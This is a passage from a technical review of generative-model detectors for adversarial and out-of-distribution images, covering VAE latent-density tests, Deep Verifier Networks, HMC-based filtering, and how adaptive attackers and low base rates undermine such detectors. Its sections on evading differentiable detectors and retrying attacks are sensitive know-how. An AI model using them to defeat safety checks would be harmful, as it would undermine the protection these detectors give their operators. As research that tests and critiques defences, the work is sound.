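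Fetaya's team then put MNIST digits on backgrounds from CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still classified the digits with 98% accuracy, but it again assigned the blends likelihoods as high as those of real images. Complicated backgrounds were therefore enough to cause the failure, even when the classes were easy to tell apart.

Fetaya and colleagues conclude that an attacker can move from one class's normal distribution to another's in the CIFAR-10 model without crossing a region of low likelihood. However, the stretching term in a flow's likelihood could hide a fall in latent density between the clusters. A latent test like Ghosh's might therefore still reject some of the blends, but Fetaya and colleagues don't report one.

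They also criticise Ghosh's work for using simple datasets and testing only FGSM, a relatively weak attack. The criticism of the datasets is fair, but Ghosh's team also tested stronger attacks, including one aimed at both thresholds.

### A nearly perfect model can still fail

Fetaya and colleagues also proved that a generative classifier can model the data almost perfectly and still accept adversarial inputs. Their example uses a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, surrounded by a thin shell of thickness Δ. Nearly all of class 0 lies in the shell and nearly all of class 1 lies much farther out, but a small fraction λ₁ of class 0 and an even smaller fraction λ₂ of class 1 lie inside the ball.

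The model describes class 1 perfectly but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and shell together. This error is tiny in high dimensions because nearly all of the volume is in the shell. With d = 500, Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 1 in 10,000 and λ₂ = 1 in 100 million, the KL divergence between model and data is below 0.002 nats in both directions.

A point inside the ball belongs to class 0 with a probability of 99.99%, but the model gives class 0 a probability of about 2 in 10 trillion. Almost half of the data lies in the shell, and an attacker can move any of those points into the ball by shifting it at most 0.1. This raises the point's likelihood under the model, so a test for low likelihood can't catch the attack.

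Real images may not have this geometry, but the example shows that a close fit to the data gives no general guarantee. The ball is like the region around the origin of a high-dimensional normal distribution, where the density is very high but data almost never fall.

### Checking another classifier's label

A generative model can also protect an existing classifier without replacing it. *Deep Verifier Networks* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2021) trains a VAE on pictures and their true labels. When the classifier assigns a label y to a new picture x, the VAE estimates p(x|y) to check whether the picture fits the label. If the classifier labels an altered picture of a cat as a dog, the VAE checks how well the picture fits the label "dog". The mismatch should be easier to detect than a slight oddity in a picture of a cat.

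The encoder doesn't receive the label, and an extra training penalty discourages class information in the code. The code should then describe things like pose and background, while the decoder gets the class from the label. This is meant to prevent the decoder from learning to work without the label, the same problem that Fetaya's team found.

Deep Verifier Networks use latent density explicitly. When estimating the likelihood, Che and colleagues replace the prior p(z) with the aggregated posterior q(z). They don't compute q(z) from the training codes. Instead, they train a small network, D, to tell samples from the prior apart from codes of training images. If D(z) is the probability that a code came from the prior, an ideal D gives

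q(z) = p(z) × (1 − D(z)) / D(z)

In the earlier one-dimensional example, D would be 0.98 in the middle of the hole and 0.28 at the centre of a cluster. The correction would therefore divide the density in the hole by about 45 and multiply the density at the cluster centre by about 2.6.

Che's team give two reasons why an unfamiliar picture should get a low score. If its code has low latent density, q(z) lowers the score directly. If its code lies among the training codes, the decoder should produce an ordinary picture of the proposed class, which will match the input poorly. The method can therefore work even if unfamiliar inputs do not gather in low-density regions.

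They removed parts of the method one at a time, with CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the outliers.

| Version | Outliers caught while accepting 95% of inliers | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| Prior instead of aggregated posterior | 95.3 | 96.7 |
| No penalty on class information in the code | 62.6 | 84.7 |
| Encoder also receives the label | 93.7 | 95.5 |

*In percent.*

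Using latent density cuts the share of missed outliers from 4.7% to 1.6%. This suggests that some images of house numbers have codes where the prior is higher than the aggregated posterior. But separating the class from the code matters far more. The test also covers only one pair of datasets.

The method also detected three standard attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers with a ROC AUC of 95% or more, compared with 78% to 99% for the best of the other methods on a ResNet classifier. These attacks were designed to fool only the classifier, not the verifier. In image captioning, where the "label" is a sentence, the ROC AUC for out-of-distribution pictures was only 61% to 74%.

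Che and colleagues also built verifiers from Glow and PixelCNN, and both reached about 98.5% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Yet Nalisnick and colleagues found that Glow assigns higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images, and Che and colleagues also report this tendency. If a label adds only a few bits, it shouldn't reverse a gap of thousands of bits, so Glow's strong results need an explanation. They also suggest that a high score doesn't require a correction for latent density.

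### Moving the code by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Glazunov proposes a filter that doesn't use labels. An engineer trains a VAE on the classifier's training images and places it in front of the classifier, without needing to know the classifier's weights or architecture. The same VAE can protect any classifier trained on those images. But the filter can't check whether an image matches its label. If a decoded attack produces an ordinary-looking 8 that a classifier labels as a 3, a verifier could compare the image with the label 3, but this filter would find nothing unusual about the image.

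The filter has a second stage that tries to identify the kind of problem:

1. Encode the picture, decode the code and compute the hole indicator. If the indicator is below its threshold, accept the picture as an inlier.
2. Otherwise, run a fixed number of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) steps from the encoder's code and decode the final code.
3. Measure how similar the picture is to the first reconstruction and to the new one, using multi-scale structural similarity.
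4. If the two similarities differ by more than a threshold, report an attack. If not, report an outlier.

HMC treats the code as a ball on a hilly surface whose height is −log[p(x|z)p(z)]. Codes that reconstruct the image well and are likely under the prior lie in the valleys. Each step gives the ball a random push, simulates its path, and accepts or rejects the new position based on the change in total energy. After several steps, the code tends to settle in a valley if one is nearby.

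As described earlier, HMC can often find a better code after an attack on the encoder, which should improve the reconstruction a lot. An outlier's reconstruction should stay poor because no code reproduces it well.

| Problematic input | Change in similarity after HMC |
|---|---|
| Attacks on the VAE's encoder | 0.37 to 0.42 |
| Outliers | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Attacks on a separate classifier | 0.01 to 0.09 |

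*Results on MNIST. Similarity is 1 for identical images.*

A threshold of 0.2 would separate the average encoder attack from the other two groups. But no threshold can separate outliers from attacks on a classifier, because the range for outliers lies entirely inside the range for those attacks. The procedure would label both "outlier", even though it is partly meant to protect classifiers from attack. According to the dissertation's summary, the algorithm accurately distinguishes inliers, outliers and two kinds of adversarial input, but the algorithm has only three possible outputs.

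The procedure also does not use the direction of the change in similarity between an input and its reconstruction. Similarity fell for the FGSM attacks described earlier, so if it reliably rose for outliers, the direction might help distinguish outliers from these attacks.

Confusing adversarial inputs with out-of-distribution ones does little harm if the system only needs to reject them, since the first stage has already flagged both. The confusion matters to an operator who wants to know whether someone is attacking the system.

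Ghosh's method relabels rejected pictures using a similar search. In Ghosh's model the encoder is also the classifier, so an attack on the classifier also attacks the encoder. The search usually found a code with the right label, which fits Glazunov's finding that HMC found better codes for attacked digits.

Of the methods described here, only Ghosh's latent test and Che's corrected likelihood compare a picture's code with the locations of the training codes. The hole indicator and HMC don't measure latent density.

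### Diffusion and autoregressive classifiers

In 2025 and 2026, the leading image and text generators were diffusion and autoregressive models, both of which can classify by Bayes' rule. An autoregressive classifier predicts an image piece by piece under each possible label and adds up the log probabilities. If the pieces are pixels, the model has no latent code, so there is no latent density to measure. These models can be more accurate than VAEs. Li and colleagues cite 72.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one such model, a label-conditioned PixelCNN++. But Fetaya and colleagues saw PixelCNN++ fail in ways similar to their flow model.

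A diffusion classifier adds noise to a picture and has the model predict that noise once for each label. It repeats this at many noise levels and chooses the label with the smallest average error. With suitable weights, the error gives a lower bound on log p(x|y), so it plays the same role as the ELBO in a VAE.

Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, come closer to using latent density. They add noise to the codes from a VAE's encoder instead of to pixels, so the prediction error for a given label estimates how dense that label's training codes are around a picture's code. But the usual classification rule only compares this estimate across labels, so a code in an empty region still gets the label with the smallest error, just as picture B got the label "shirt".

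To reject such a code, the classifier would also need a threshold on the density estimate. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes using this kind of density to detect unfamiliar inputs. Fetaya's objection would still apply to any check of the label, because a code with thousands of coordinates contains far more information about other details than about the class.

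## How far can such a flag be trusted?

A detector with a high ROC AUC can still fail in real use, where conditions are likely to be less favourable than in the tests described so far. In those tests, most attackers ignored the detector, the test sets usually held similar numbers of problematic and ordinary inputs, and most images were at most 32 pixels wide.

### Why a density score can become a target

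A latent-density score is computed by differentiable functions. The encoder turns a picture into a code, and a formula turns the code into −log q(z). Anyone who has the VAE can therefore calculate how a small change to any pixel would raise or lower the score, just as FGSM calculates the effect on a classifier's loss. An attacker can use this to look for a picture that fools the classifier and has a score below the detector's threshold.

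In the one-dimensional example with clusters at −0.95 and +0.95, a score threshold of about 2.33 flags 5% of inliers. A code at 0.30 scores 2.76 and is flagged, but moving it 0.06 towards the nearer cluster brings its score below the threshold. If the encoder's Lipschitz constant is 5, the bound allows a change of about 0.012 per pixel, or three steps on the 0-to-255 scale, to move the code that far.

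The attacker's task is often even easier, because an ordinary picture already passes the detector and the attacker only has to alter it without disturbing its latent code. In the small greyscale models, the picture can change slightly in at least 764 independent directions while all 20 of the encoder's outputs stay fixed, and the classifier may respond to some of these changes.

The hole indicator is harder for an attacker to keep low because it also depends on how well the decoder reproduces the altered pixels. But it too is differentiable, so an attacker can use its gradients. Removing the gradients wouldn't necessarily help, since the boundary attack that Fetaya's team used doesn't need them and evaded their CIFAR-10 detector every time.

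### What informed attackers achieved

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. One detector used a kernel density estimate, but in the classifier's last hidden layer rather than a VAE's latent space. It compared an image's features with those of training images that had the label the classifier assigned to it.

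On CIFAR-10, this detector failed even against attackers who ignored it, because the altered picture had a higher density score than the original 80% of the time. On MNIST, it caught attackers who ignored it. Informed attackers evaded it, but they had to change the digits by an average distance of 3.81 instead of 2.05, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. Attackers who had to build their own density estimate, from 5% of the training data that the defender hadn't used, needed no larger changes than these.

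The CIFAR-10 result may not carry over to a VAE. An attack that makes a classifier label an image as a dog pushes the image's features in the last layers towards those of real dogs, and this detector uses those same features to find neighbours. A separate VAE doesn't share them, so an attacker who ignores the VAE doesn't get this advantage. The results for informed attackers are more likely to carry over, because they depend only on being able to calculate or approximate the score. Keeping the VAE secret may not help much if it was trained on a public dataset, since an attacker could train a similar one.

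In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen recent defences. One was the deep Bayes classifier, whose detection methods Li and colleagues had described as effective against many recent attacks. Tramèr's team attacked the bottleneck design, which had been the most robust, along with its divergence test.

| Outcome | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
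|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | below 5 | below 5 |
| Attacks detected when the attacker ignored the detector | 20 | 10 |
| Success against classifier and detector together | about 90 | 100 |

*In percent. Changes were at most 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 8 on the 0-to-255 scale on CIFAR-10.*

The divergence test compares class probabilities, so these attacks didn't have to defeat a check on latent density. But Tramèr and colleagues also found that the terms for reconstruction and the density of the code barely differed between classes. Almost the whole decision came from the small network that predicts a label from the code. Fetaya's team similarly found that a label has little effect on an image's likelihood.

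The attack's shortfall on MNIST seems to come from chance. The model draws ten random codes per class, and it mislabelled unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time when it classified them repeatedly. With the random draws fixed, the attack succeeded every time. The hole indicator is also a random score, so an image near the threshold could be flagged on one run and pass on the next. If an image's log-likelihoods are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from ten codes is typically off by about 24%, and one from 100 codes by about 7%.

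Another of the thirteen defences resembles the hole indicator more closely. It adds random noise to a picture and checks whether the classifier's scores change, on the theory that adversarial inputs are less stable. Its developers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10, but it detected none by an informed attacker. Tramèr's team call it a common misconception that every attack can be detected by looking for the peculiarities of standard attacks.

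### Were the VAE detectors tested this way?

Glazunov's attack on the encoder maximises the change in the encoder's output and has no term for the hole indicator. The high detection rates were therefore measured against an attacker who knows the VAE but doesn't try to keep the score low. The attack also doesn't try to fool the classifier behind the filter. An attacker who wanted a wrong label from that classifier would have good reason to leave the latent code unchanged.

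An attacker who only wants to cause disruption could still use the encoder attack, because the filter rejects 80% of attacked digits at the threshold that flags about 9% of ordinary ones. The rejected digits may include some that a person could still read easily. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier detectors for treating adversarial inputs as out-of-distribution. Rejecting an altered digit would be a mistake if a classifier could still label it correctly.

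Ghosh's team did test an attack aimed at both of their thresholds, and it never succeeded. This is better evidence than Glazunov's, but it isn't conclusive, because the attack itself may have been weak. Nearly all of the defences that Tramèr's team defeated had already survived their developers' own tests against informed attackers. Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector that randomly switches off parts of the classifier. Their first informed attack left 60% of the altered pictures detectable, but a revised one succeeded 98% of the time.

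Work from 2025 and 2026 examines informed attackers against related detectors. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) studies detectors that pass a picture through an autoencoder and treat a small reconstruction error as a sign that the picture was generated. One attack moves the picture's code as far as possible from the original, which is almost the same goal as in Glazunov's encoder attack. The idea is that the largest movements take the code off the data manifold, so the decoder reconstructs the picture badly and the detector accepts it as real. Glazunov's filter would flag the same movement because it treats high scores as suspicious. An attack can therefore look easy or hard to detect depending on what the detector treats as suspicious.

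*USAD* (2026) tests its detector on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against an attacker with full access to the detector and the classifier. The detector compares groups of pictures statistically and doesn't use latent density, but the hole indicator also needs to be tested against an attacker with that access.

Attackers can also start with an outlier and alter it until it passes as ordinary. *HALO* (2025) studies this in a two-dimensional toy problem with two regions of inliers and two of outliers. A perfectly robust detector exists for this problem, but the example suggests that training a classifier to resist attacks on inliers isn't enough to find it, and that training must also include attacked outliers. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* cites earlier work in which attacks on inliers and outliers greatly reduced detection accuracy. Glazunov and Zarras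 prefer to train a VAE only on inliers, which leaves out attacked outliers.

### When problematic inputs are rare

Even without an attacker, most flags can be false alarms. If a fraction π of inputs are problematic, the detector catches a fraction T of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction F of the inliers, then

share of flags that are right = πT / [πT + (1 − π)F]

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the hole indicator's FPR80 is 12.3%. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are problematic. With outliers as the positive class, the indicator catches 800 of them and wrongly flags about 122,900 ordinary inputs, so only about 0.65% of its flags are correct. The next table applies the same calculation to other results for the hole indicator.

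| Inliers | Problematic inputs | FPR80 (%) | False alarms | Flags that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.28 | 2,800 | 22 |
| MNIST | Attacks on the encoder | 9.06 | 90,500 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 12.30 | 122,900 | 0.65 |
| MNIST zeros and ones | Other digits | 16.1 | 160,800 | 0.49 |
| SVHN | CW attacks | 56.21 | 561,500 | 0.14 |

*For a million inputs, 1,000 of them problematic, with 800 caught.*

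In the last row, only about one flag in 700 is right. If inliers were the positive class instead, an FPR80 of 12.3% would mean that the detector catches 877 of the outliers but flags 20% of the inliers. Only 0.44% of the flags would then be right, so the conclusion would be much the same.

This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because their test sets contain so many outliers. With equal numbers of photographs and house numbers, the threshold that has 0.65% precision here would have 87%. ROC AUC doesn't show the problem either, because it doesn't depend on the proportion of outliers.

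A stricter threshold makes a larger share of the flags right but catches fewer problematic inputs. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of attacks caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the scores of photographs and house numbers follow bell curves of equal width, which fits both published figures for this pair fairly well, the hole indicator would catch a little over a third of the house numbers at that rate, and about 3.5% of its flags would be right. An indicator that catches 80% of the problematic inputs would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% for half of its flags to be right. With 10,000 held-out inliers, only the eight highest scores would lie above such a threshold, so it would be hard to set accurately.

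False alarms also add to the work of any second check. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 123,700 flags in the CIFAR-10 example would need about 344 hours. Glazunov's second stage would have to run HMC on all of these flagged inputs, and he acknowledges that HMC may be too slow for real-time use.

A score that is nearly useless for finding one bad picture in a thousand could still work well as a warning that the source has changed, because the problematic inputs then arrive together. If a camera breaks and every picture becomes an outlier, the share of pictures flagged rises from about 12% to 80%. Among 100 ordinary pictures, we would expect about 12 flags, give or take three, so 80 would be unmistakable.

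Attackers can exploit the rarity of attacks by trying repeatedly. If a detector has an 80% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, at least one of ten attempts gets through 89% of the time. The roughly eight flags from the failed attempts would be easy to overlook among more than 100,000 false alarms.

### Small images and easy comparisons

Glazunov presents medical diagnosis and self-driving cars as important uses for robust networks, but the images in his experiments contain only 784 to 3,072 values each. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, contains 150,528 values.

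Small datasets can also have peculiarities that make attacks easy to detect. Carlini and Wagner examined a detector that found a clear statistical difference between ordinary and attacked MNIST digits. The difference came from the border of the picture, which is almost always black in MNIST but slightly brighter after an attack. On CIFAR-10, they detected no difference.

The same border could affect the hole indicator. A decoder trained on digits learns that border pixels are almost certainly black, but the training loss is nearly the same whether it gives them a 0.03% or a 0.005% chance of being white, so their log-odds may vary considerably between latent codes. This variation has no effect on the score of a digit with a black border, but if the border is slightly bright, the log-likelihood varies too. Blackening the border of each attacked digit before scoring it would test this. If detection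 became much worse, the perfect result for FGSM on MNIST would be due more to the border than to holes in the latent space.

Encoder attacks were harder to detect when the inliers were more varied. The ROC AUC was 99.98% when the inliers were only zeros and ones, 97.89% for all ten digits and 93.40% for clothing. Three results are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect similar performance on ordinary photographs.

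The most direct evidence on richer images comes from the Mars Rover and Galaxy Zoo experiments, where detection was much weaker than the hole indicator achieved on small images. The adversarial codes that Zhou and colleagues found in a large image generator stayed close to their starting points, but this may be because each search ran for at most 50 steps.

Outliers that resemble the training data are harder to detect than those in the usual benchmarks. In the spherical VAE trained on zeros and ones, the hole indicator's FPR80 was 5.6% for pictures of clothing and 16.1% for the other eight digits. Performance drops more with other scores. Huang's combined score was nearly perfect at separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN but barely better than chance at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from their mirror images.

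Missing a close outlier isn't always a failure, though. A mirrored photograph of a cat comes from a different distribution, but a classifier will probably still call it a cat. A photograph of an unfamiliar mushroom may look much more like the training data and still get a dangerously wrong label. Benchmarks that expect a detector to flag every image from another dataset don't distinguish these cases. Recording whether the classifier was wrong would make the results more useful to an operator.

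Evidence from other kinds of data is more varied but still limited, and comes mainly from the studies of computing jobs, a particle accelerator and collaborative inference. In the collaborative inference study, Yousefi and Debroy chose latent shift and reconstruction error because the attack they studied tends to increase both, but a different attack might not increase both.

Their results also show how much a false-alarm rate can depend on ordinary conditions such as noise on the connection. If one in 1,000 inputs were an attack, about 19% of the inputs their simple detector flagged on a clean connection would be attacks. On a noisy connection, where false alarms were far more common, about 0.3% would be.
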